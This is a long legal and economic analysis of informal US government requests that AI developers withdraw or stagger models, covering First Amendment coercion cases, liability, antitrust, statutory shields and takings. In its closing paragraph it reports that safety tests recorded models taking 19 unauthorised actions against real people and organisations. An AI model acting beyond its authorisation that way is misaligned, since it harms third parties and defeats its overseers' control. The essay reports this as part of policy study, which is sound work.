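Officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by asking instead of ordering. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The letters thanked him in advance for cooperating and reminded him that the commission could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask how he had responded. The distributor stopped supplying the books, the publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's system of informal censorship was unconstitutional.

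The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA pursue its claim. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they violate the First Amendment if the company could reasonably take their conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and how the company understood the message.

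Most of these signs were present on 12 June. Officials set a 90-minute deadline and warned of export controls, and Lutnick's department issues export licences. A court would probably find a threat, but Anthropic would also have to show that officials made the threat to suppress speech. If they sincerely feared hackers, they could say they were warning the company about a law they were entitled to enforce. That defence would be weaker if the export law did not cover remote access to a model.

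Anthropic could avoid the question of whether Claude's answers are speech by arguing that officials were punishing the company for its own opinions. It won with that argument against the Pentagon in a San Francisco court, but it would need evidence that officials had the same motive in June, and Sacks denies that they did.

The coercion argument is simpler when officials object to an opinion. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from AI companies because chatbots had ranked President Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE, a free speech group, notes that no lawsuit followed but thinks the threat of one created considerable pressure to revise the answers. A request to withdraw a model over such a ranking would closely resemble *Bantam Books*.

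Users must also prove that the government caused the company to act. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that official pressure caused the removals they complained about or was likely to cause more.

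*Rosado v. Bondi*, a recent case about a Facebook group and an app that track immigration agents, shows how much the evidence matters. The creators of the Chicago group and the app, Eyes Up, accused federal officials of making Facebook and Apple remove the group and the app. Attorney General Pam Bondi had boasted that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", according to a passage of the ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In April, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled for the creators, finding that Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had made thinly veiled threats of prosecution.

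Alonso's order in May prohibits formal and informal pressure. In August he refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. The developer of ICEBlock has brought a similar suit in Washington, *Aaron v. Bondi*. The government, relying on *Murthy*, argues that Apple removed the app for its own reasons. In March the developer added details about threats that unnamed federal officials had made to Apple, according to the Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

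Users of a withdrawn AI model could easily show that the government caused the withdrawal if the developer had publicly refused until an order came, as Anthropic did. This would be much harder to show if the developer agreed after a private call and announced only that it was improving the model's safety. The developer would know about the threat but might not want to sue an agency that controls its export licences. In June, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act to address this kind of pressure. The Cato Institute argues that officials should have to disclose such communications publicly, except for classified and private information.

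## Liability for companies that comply

If a developer withdraws a model, customers could sue for breach of contract, shareholders could sue for mismanagement, and people hurt by the failure of a service that depended on the model could sue for negligence. If several developers acted together, consumers, rivals and antitrust enforcers could also sue. A developer that obeyed a government order has a good defense to most of these claims, but one that agreed to a request has to defend the withdrawal as its own decision.

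### Customers and the Legion lawsuit

American contract law generally excuses a company that breaks a contract to obey a government order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company must have acted in good faith, which may include asking for an exemption if it had a realistic chance of getting one. This excuse doesn't cover a company that complies with a request, so the company has to rely on its terms of service.

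In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believed its services were at risk or under attack, if a customer broke certain rules, or if the law prohibited the service. Anthropic accepted no liability for such a suspension. For other claims, the terms ruled out compensation for lost profits and capped damages at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms also allowed suspension where the law required it or to prevent a credible risk of harm.

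These clauses easily cover an order. They cover a request only if the developer believes there is a risk. A developer that agrees with officials about the danger is therefore fairly safe from liability, while one that thinks the danger is small and complies to avoid a dispute is more exposed. If Anthropic had granted the request on 12 June, customers could have quoted its own view that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model.

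Most customers would still recover little. A customer that spends $10,000 a month on a model loses about $6,000 worth of service in an 18-day shutdown. Even if the suspension broke the contract, the customer could claim at most $120,000, and nothing for lost profits, which are usually the larger loss. Large companies that negotiate their own contracts may have better terms.

The only customer known to have gone to court in June, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government rather than Anthropic. Legion, a San Jose company with some staff in Canada, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It told the court that it had lost the tool at the centre of its development work "instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The complaint also relied on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 (MLex's *Anthropic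 customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)), although that contract was with Anthropic.

Legion had good reasons to do so. It wanted the model back, and only the government could allow that. Legion also gave Anthropic a defence by stating in its complaint that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Anthropic's position was a little weaker against customers with no foreign staff. An all-American firm could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut it off, though Anthropic's inability to check nationality would probably have been a sufficient answer. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks when Legion sued. But The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes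 both models as still offline, which fits Anthropic's dates.

Legion dropped the suit once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion could not have won damages, because the main federal law for challenging agency decisions does not allow them.

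### Shareholders and injured outsiders

Shareholders would have a hard time winning a suit over a withdrawal, whether it was voluntary or legally required. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, rarely second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and directors who knowingly break the law to protect profits can be personally liable. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, so they could justify granting a request. A publicly traded company faces a larger risk if it conceals a government request by announcing routine safety improvements, because investors may sue it for misleading them.

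People outside the contract are not bound by the terms of service. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort emergency calls, the model is withdrawn overnight, and a patient dies while staff work through the backlog. The family would probably sue the hospital first. To win against the developer, they would have to show that it owed the patient a duty of care and that the sudden withdrawal was unreasonable. The developer would have a strong defence if a government order had required the withdrawal. If the developer had instead agreed to a request, a jury might ask why it didn't give a day's warning or move the hospital to an older model.

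A developer can also face lawsuits for refusing. Once officials have told it that criminals can use its model to attack hospitals, it can no longer claim it didn't know, and the victims of a later attack would use the request as evidence. Congress may add to this pressure. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

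### Developers that act together

Suppose officials find a jailbreak that works on three companies' best models. Each company might agree to withdraw its model only if the others did, because otherwise its customers would move to a rival. That would be an agreement among competitors to reduce supply, which American courts usually treat as illegal whatever the reason.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyses a similar plan, in which developers would jointly stop building more powerful models. A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, because the law against conspiracies requires an agreement. Mutual promises, compliance checks and consequences for cheating would make a joint pause work, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive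 bidding endangered the public. Companies that each obey a binding legal mandate, however, are not conspiring.

A request from officials does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to prop up prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, since only Congress could grant it. An informal assurance would also not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Companies can ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion beforehand, but the answer often takes months, according to Just Security.

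AI companies already face an antitrust lawsuit over a proposed joint slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one on 12 September and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some safety conversations. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, arguing that the slowdown would reduce the value of what they paid for (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

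The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It also stresses that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act. The lack of compulsion would not help plaintiffs if each company had obeyed a withdrawal order.

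### Five existing shields

Congress has protected companies from liability when they help the government in other emergencies. These protections differ most in whether they cover a company that acted voluntarily.

| Shield | What triggers it | What it covers | Does voluntary action count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | A rule, regulation or order under the Act | Damages and penalties for anything that results from complying | Not on its face |
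| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A presidential finding of a threat, then an agreement the government approves | Antitrust claims, and contract claims over emergency action | Yes, within the agreement |
| Telecom immunity, 2008 | A certificate from the attorney general to the court | Civil suits over help to intelligence agencies | Yes, for past help that officials had requested in writing |
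| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Monitoring or sharing under the Act's rules | Suits over monitoring networks and sharing threat data, including antitrust claims over sharing | Yes, but not for withdrawing a service |
| PREP Act, 2005 | A declaration by the health secretary | Injury claims over emergency medical products, except for wilful misconduct | Yes |

#### Orders under the Defense Production Act

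Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, codified under *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, protects a company from liability for acts "resulting directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later strikes down the order. The coverage of indirect results would have been useful to Anthropic in June, when it cut off Americans in order to obey a restriction on foreigners. But the Commerce Department acted under export law, which seems to have no equivalent protection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does protect people who follow its directions in good faith, so a company that withdrew a model in good faith under sanctions law would be protected.

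It is less clear whether section 707 could cover a request. An Energy Department regulation protects compliance with an "official action", and a phone call asking for help is unlikely to count. Courts have sometimes been more generous. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the airline had won about $25 million because its jets arrived late while the manufacturer gave priority to Vietnam War orders. The Pentagon had mostly requested that priority informally. An appeals court overturned the award and held that informal requests could also excuse the delays, because officials had the power to compel compliance. A developer that gave in to a threat of export controls could try the same argument, though export law has no similar liability protection to support it.

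#### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest existing match to a voluntary withdrawal. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the president can bring companies together to make an agreement if he finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include preparing for emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission help develop and monitor the agreement.

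A company that follows an approved plan has a defence to antitrust claims, but it must prove that the government authorised and actively supervised the agreement. It loses the defence if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law (U.S. Code). The same law also provides a defence to breach of contract claims if emergency action under the plan was the main cause of the breach. The company must still do what it can to limit the customer's losses.

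Developers and officials could use Section 708 to agree in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before all developers whose models have the same flaw suspend the affected capability. Negotiations would take time, as in 2020, when the government took about five months after declaring the Covid-19 emergency to put an agreement on medical supplies into effect. Once a plan was agreed, companies could carry it out within hours. Section 708 would not stop injury claims by outsiders, and the September accord does not appear to use it.

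Both shields are permanent, so the government could still approve a voluntary agreement if Congress let the Act's power to compel lapse.

#### The telecom immunity of 2008

After the attacks of September 2001, AT&T and other phone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without the usual court orders. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits after the press exposed the programme. In 2006 Vaughn Walker, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case against AT&T and wrote that no reasonable company in its position could have believed the alleged surveillance was legal.

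Two years later, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required judges to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified one of several facts, for example that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the programme and that officials had determined it was lawful. A judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it, and could review that evidence in secret. Walker dismissed the cases in 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal.

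The appeals court let a separate suit against the government continue, but that suit failed ten years later because the customers could not prove their case without state secrets. They therefore got no remedy from the companies or the government. Qwest, another phone company, had reportedly refused to help without a court order. The immunity did not benefit Qwest, and future executives could infer from it that Congress would protect them if they complied.

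#### Shared warnings and emergency medicine

The 2015 cyber act protects companies that share information about threats. That information could include a way of defeating a security control. The act would be more useful to a company in Amazon's position than to one in Anthropic's. Even Amazon's call to officials might not have qualified, because companies generally have to share information with the government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security.

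Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a draft bill in June would have extended it until fiscal 2035. A company that must first check whether the Act still protects it may contact the government late or not at all.

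The PREP Act is a better model for compensating victims than for handling withdrawals. It protects companies that supply vaccines, drugs and equipment in an emergency from liability for injuries caused by using those products, whereas withdrawing an AI model would mostly hurt people who could no longer use it. The Act pairs this immunity with a compensation fund, but people have only a year to claim, and by 2025 the fund had paid a few dozen of more than 13,000 Covid claims.

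### What the AI bills leave out

The AI Kill Switch Act has no immunity clause, so a company that obeyed an order would have to rely on ordinary contract law. That would probably excuse it from its obligations to customers, but the bill does not cover injury claims or cloud companies that stop selling a model because its developer received an order. The bill exempts what a company submits to the secretary from public records laws, so journalists could not get the information through records requests. A plaintiff could still ask a judge to make the company hand over its own records, including the operating data that the bill requires it to preserve.

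The Hawley-Murphy bill and the House Democrats' draft would add to developers' liability, but the administration may be moving to reduce it for companies that report incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that in November officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report serious incidents. That advice concerns penalties from regulators, so even if agencies follow it, it would not stop a customer or an injured person from suing.

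### Whether a shield would speed up withdrawals

The argument for a liability shield is that a developer should not have to work out its exposure to thousands of contracts while attackers are using its model. Its lawyers know that a court will judge the decision years later, with information nobody had on the day. A shield would let them approve a withdrawal more quickly, especially where a hospital or bank has negotiated strict service guarantees. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes a similar argument about antitrust law, which may deter safety cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial.

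However, developers' terms already block most customer claims, and a liability shield would not replace lost revenue. Anthropic did not mention a fear of lawsuits in its public statements about its refusal in June, so a shield would probably have made little difference. It would matter more to cloud companies, to developers with large negotiated contracts, and above all to companies that officials asked to act together.

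One argument against shielding companies from liability is that it would remove a check on improper government requests. A company that might have to defend a withdrawal in court has a reason to ask what law applies and to see the evidence. With blanket immunity, it could agree without asking, and officials would have less reason to prepare a lawful order. They could also make requests more often, since customers would bear the losses. Lawsuits also reveal facts, and dismissing the phone cases ended one of the few ways the public could learn what the phone companies had done.

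Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an antitrust exemption and call the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead supports protection for safety agreements but wants it narrow enough that companies can't use it to cover ordinary collusion. Section 708's requirement of active government supervision is a reasonable way to do that.

### Compensation from the government

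If the developer is immune, injured customers must seek compensation from someone else. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use, but courts seldom apply that rule to an order that stops a business from operating. In 1942 the government ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners would move to metals needed for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the mine owners were owed nothing because the government had not taken over the mines or the gold. An order to suspend a model looks similar to the order that closed the mines.

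Customers have an even weaker claim. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and Omnia, a trading company, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation in 1923 because the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. Legion would have faced the same objection if it had sought money for its 18 days without Fable 5.

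A developer that complies voluntarily probably gives up even this slim chance unless the government coerced it, because a taking requires the government to compel something. In a 2014 case, car dealers argued that the government had made General Motors and Chrysler drop them as a condition of bailout money. A federal appeals court held that coercive pressure on a company can amount to a taking, but persuasion cannot. A developer that had given in on 12 June could have cited the 90-minute deadline and the warning about export controls as evidence of coercion, but it would have found coercion harder to prove than a developer holding a letter.

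A company may be able to get compensation even if the order was unlawful. In 2024 the same appeals court let landlords seek payment for the Covid-19 ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had found that the agency behind it had probably exceeded its powers. The landlords could argue that officials had acted in good faith within their normal duties. That precedent would help a developer ordered to withdraw a model under a doubtful reading of export law, but the developer would still have to show that the order was a taking.

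Congress can provide compensation even when the Constitution does not require it. The Agriculture Department compensates farmers for poultry it orders them to destroy because of bird flu. It pays only for birds that are still alive when officials record them, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early gets more. A similar program for AI would help most if it paid customers, and it might pay developers only if they had reported the danger promptly. Paying a developer in full for withdrawing a carelessly built model would reward carelessness.

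### How to draft a narrower shield

Congress could protect companies that cooperate without giving up most of the checks that lawsuits provide. A shield for withdrawals would need at least these terms:

- A named official makes the request in writing, or confirms a phone call within a day, and states the danger and the legal authority. In June this would have given Anthropic the written account that it lacked.
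- The shield covers only the steps officials asked for and whatever the company cannot avoid doing to carry them out. A company that uses the request to drop an unprofitable product gets no protection for that.
- Protection for a voluntary withdrawal expires after about two weeks unless a judge approves an order.
- Cloud companies that resell the model get the same protection as its developer.
- The company refunds customers for service they did not receive, warns them where it safely can, and offers a fallback model if one is available.
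- People harmed by the withdrawal can claim from the government, up to a limit. This gives officials a reason to ask for the mildest step that works.
- The company remains liable for harm that the model caused before the withdrawal.
- Officials report each request to Congress, in secret if necessary.

The two-week limit would matter most. During those two weeks, a company could act on a warning without first settling whether the government had the power to compel it. After that, the protection would end unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. The company could still keep the model offline if it agreed with them about the danger, but only under its own terms of service and at its own risk.

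## Why developers and officials stay informal

A liability shield that required written requests and reports to Congress would make officials give reasons and leave a record, which they have mostly avoided doing. Developers have often gone along with the unwritten arrangement, even while complaining about it, because both sides gain from it. Some of those gains appear in documents and public statements, and the rest are inferences from how people behaved.

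### What officials avoid

In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

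On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI permission for a wide launch. A White House official disputed this in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

According to the official, OpenAI would have taken the blame if someone had misused GPT-5.6 after the launch, and it also had to answer to customers for the delay. This may be why officials preferred to ask, but that is an inference. The official was also defending the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing.

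An informal request also lets officials postpone proving their case. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that senior officials met on the morning of 12 June to discuss Fable 5, then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. Lutnick had to name a legal power in a letter only after that failed, and lawyers soon found weaknesses in the grounds he chose. If Anthropic had agreed, there would have been no letter for them to examine.

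Informal requests are also harder to challenge in court. Brito (2014) writes that agencies often rely on informal pronouncements to avoid regulatory review within the executive branch and other checks that slow them down. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, had a written directive to challenge, whereas a company that officials left off the GPT-5.6 list would have had only a conversation. OpenAI was also describing that restriction as voluntary.

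Officials may also stay informal because they cannot get anything stronger. After the GPT-5.6 request, David Sacks wrote that the president had been right to favour innovation and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A formal licensing rule would have reopened the dispute that had delayed the executive order for weeks. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes a similar situation in pollution policy, where governments may use voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition rules out a tax. This explanation fits the GPT-5.6 case about as well as blame avoidance does.

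### What developers gain

OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its safety framework, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's published promises therefore did not require the limited release. The company called it a "short-term step" and said it was the best route to wide availability within weeks.

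OpenAI had some influence over the terms of this bargain. It proposed names for the customer list, and the government gave feedback. It also sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Altman told staff he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks" later, and the release came 13 days after the preview began.

Because the request was voluntary, OpenAI could grant it while rejecting it as a precedent, which a statute would not have allowed. In a memo to staff, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model", and OpenAI also objected publicly. Anthropic feared a precedent too, but it responded by refusing, arguing that if officials applied the standard behind the June order to the whole industry, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

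Developers may prefer requests because they carry no fines or reporting duties, but this is an inference, since no developer has said so publicly. A company that agrees to a request faces nothing like the fine of up to $20 million a day proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act. It can also keep the details private. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 organisations that first received GPT-5.6, or say what kind they were.

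Banking shows that companies can do well under oversight that outsiders cannot see. Zaring (2023), in *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation*, notes that American banks prosper although their regulation is heavy, secret and largely free of court review. But the officials dealing with AI developers lack the strong statutory powers that back bank regulators' private conversations.

The evidence that developers cooperate to prevent a law is weaker. Internet companies have probably done so. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) cites research suggesting that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube timed their shared database of terrorist material to make European regulation less likely. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for legislation. A company can want a law on its own terms and still hope that cooperation will prevent a harsher one. This is consistent with OpenAI's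 support for shutdown controls but not for court orders to block risky models.

### Agreements made under threat

Economists studied this kind of bargain in pollution control long before anyone asked for the withdrawal of an AI model. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator that offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement while the legislature might impose a stricter rule. The firm signs if the cost of the agreement, *V*, is less than the cost of the rule, *M*, multiplied by the probability, *p*, that the legislature acts.

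That comparison limits what a regulator can get by asking. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, showed that the result also depends on bargaining power. A strong regulator can push the firm close to the most it would accept, while a strong firm can offer just enough to make the regulator prefer the agreement to waiting for a law. The agreement may leave the environment cleaner or dirtier than the law would have.

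Other economists found further complications:

- Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warned that some agreements could leave society worse off and even raise firms' costs.
- Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, considered a whole industry that must meet a joint target to avoid a tax. Each firm would like the others to do the work, but some firms still have a reason to join.
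- Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, let lobbying affect the chance that the legislature acts. On that view, a developer that helps to defeat a bill on withdrawal also improves the terms of its next voluntary deal.

Dawson and Segerson's result applies only partly here. Officials can threaten one AI developer at a time, as they did in June, so a developer cannot count on its rivals' cooperation to protect it.

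Legal scholars have argued more about whether officials should govern this way. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends threats as an alternative to rules when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, for example after a new technology appears. He finds them much harder to justify in a settled industry. His argument fits June 2026 well, because the executive order was ten days old and there was no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. It becomes weaker as officials and developers agree on tests and thresholds, which officials could then write into rules.

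Álvarez Ugarte surveys studies of American environmental and securities regulation suggesting that companies are more likely to adopt voluntary measures when officials press them. He also examined 92 events from 2021 that a trial court described in the dispute over federal pressure on social media companies. Of these, 51 were emails, 14 meetings and two calls, so almost three quarters took place out of public view. Critics dispute that court's account, and the Supreme Court found the evidence inadequate, so the count is better evidence of how officials communicate than of whether they coerced anyone.

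### The deals of 2008

The American government's response to the 2008 financial crisis is the best-known case of governing by negotiation. The law professors Steven Davidoff and David Zaring called it "regulation by deal" in a paper whose abstract appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*. They found that officials used contracts to avoid some legal constraints, sometimes stretched the law without truly breaking it, and cared more about closing the next deal than about consistency. Officials helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns in March, let Lehman Brothers fail in September, and rescued the insurer AIG the following day.

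In October 2008 the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and asked them to accept government capital. According to notes prepared for the meeting, regulators would require any bank that objected to accept it anyway. All nine signed that day. Officials took a similar approach with Anthropic on 12 June, but Anthropic did not agree. One reason may be that the banks received $125 billion between them, while a developer that withdraws a model receives only the government's goodwill.

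Few people could challenge the crisis deals effectively. Zaring (2014) asked why the courts, unlike the president and Congress, did not respond to the crisis. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2016), in *The Dealmaking State*, called the deals a "just barely legal way around" constitutional and administrative limits on the executive. They accepted that an emergency could justify this, but worried about presidents using deals for ordinary policy.

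### When agreeing costs less than refusing

Whether a developer should grant a withdrawal request depends partly on how likely officials are to issue an order if it refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer loses $20 million for each day a model is offline. If it agrees, it expects to be offline for 5 days and lose $100 million. If it refuses and officials issue an order, it expects to be offline for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, and lose $360 million. If it refuses and no order comes, it loses nothing.

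Refusing therefore costs *p* × $360 million on average, where *p* is the chance of an order. Agreeing is cheaper if *p* is above 100/360, or about 28%. The daily loss cancels out, so the threshold depends only on the two durations and is the same for a developer that loses $2 million a day.

Agreeing has other costs. Officials can cite it as a precedent, and the developer loses the legal excuse that an order would give it against its customers. If precedent and legal exposure cost another $100 million, the threshold rises to 200/360, or about 56%. Other assumptions move it a long way:

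| Assumptions | Cost of agreeing | Cost of an order | Agree if an order is more likely than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days offline, or 18 under an order | $100 million | $360 million | 28% |
| The same, plus $100 million for precedent and legal exposure | $200 million | $360 million | 56% |
| The same, plus $200 million of lasting damage to relations if officials have to send an order | $200 million | $560 million | 36% |
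| As in the second row, but the developer expects 12 days offline if it agrees | $340 million | $360 million | 94% |

Officials may not say when a withdrawn model can return. By Anthropic's account, the request on 12 June came with few details. A developer that expects a voluntary withdrawal to last almost as long as a compulsory one has little reason to agree to it. Officials could make agreement more likely just by promising a decision within five days.

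Several explanations of Anthropic's refusal fit the calculation. The company may have thought an order unlikely, which was reasonable at first because the Commerce Department had never used this power, but less so once officials said controls were coming. It may have wanted strongly to avoid setting a precedent, as its public statement suggests. It may also have expected an export order to cut off only its foreign users. But the calculation includes only money, and Anthropic said the flaw did not justify withdrawing the model. A company that believes this may refuse even when refusing costs more.

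OpenAI made its choice two weeks later, after a rival had received an order. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown, so its cooperation was not only a reaction to the letter.

### How the order made requests more effective

The same numbers show why voluntary terms could return so soon after a compulsory withdrawal. With the extra $100 million included, the longest voluntary withdrawal worth accepting is (*p* × 360 − 100) / 20 days, where *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance of an order. That is less than half a day if *p* is 30%, and about 11 days if it is 90%. The June letter almost certainly raised every developer's estimate of *p*, so officials could then get more by asking than they could have in May.

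On 4 August the White House presented its review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Participation is voluntary, but the reported terms require substantial concessions from developers. During a review of up to 30 days, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's own staff would have limited access to it.

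The threshold for a covered model can stay classified. A developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot easily estimate whether refusing a review would bring an order, so a cautious developer will agree more often. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because publishing a test of hacking ability would reveal to adversaries what American agencies look for. Public evidence does not show how much either consideration influenced officials.

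The government also has a reason to keep the June letter's legal basis out of court, since an adverse ruling would lower *p* and officials would then get weaker terms by asking. There is no evidence that Lutnick lifted the controls to avoid Legion's lawsuit, and Anthropic's repair is enough to explain the decision.

### Who pays

Smaller developers had little say in the August framework. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, a source told Nolan. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Developers of open-weight models would avoid a review but may lose customers to rivals that look government-approved. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring had argued that the 2008 deals also created winners and losers with the government's endorsement.

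Customers who are not on the right list are at a disadvantage. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan point out that a company left out of such a system has no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. Even a well-run list would leave most businesses waiting, but published criteria would at least let them plan.

The public cannot judge whether officials asked for too much or too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Nolan quotes, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." *Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2018) explains that Congress cannot easily supervise deals with companies and that outsiders rarely have the legal standing to challenge them in court. It recommends openness, equal treatment of similar companies and a waiting period before a deal takes effect. A waiting period would defeat the purpose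 of an emergency withdrawal, but openness and equal treatment would not. Álvarez Ugarte would require officials and companies to keep records of their communications and disclose them regularly.

Other governments can lose access to a model without taking part in the discussions. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

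The institute's work is useful to any government that may have to consider a withdrawal. Nolan reports that in tests in July it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests themselves carried risks, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. But the institute's access to the models depends on the companies' agreement, and Britain has no legal right to insist on it. British ministers can complain to Washington, while the two companies have to weigh a British request against one from the US government, which controls their export licences.
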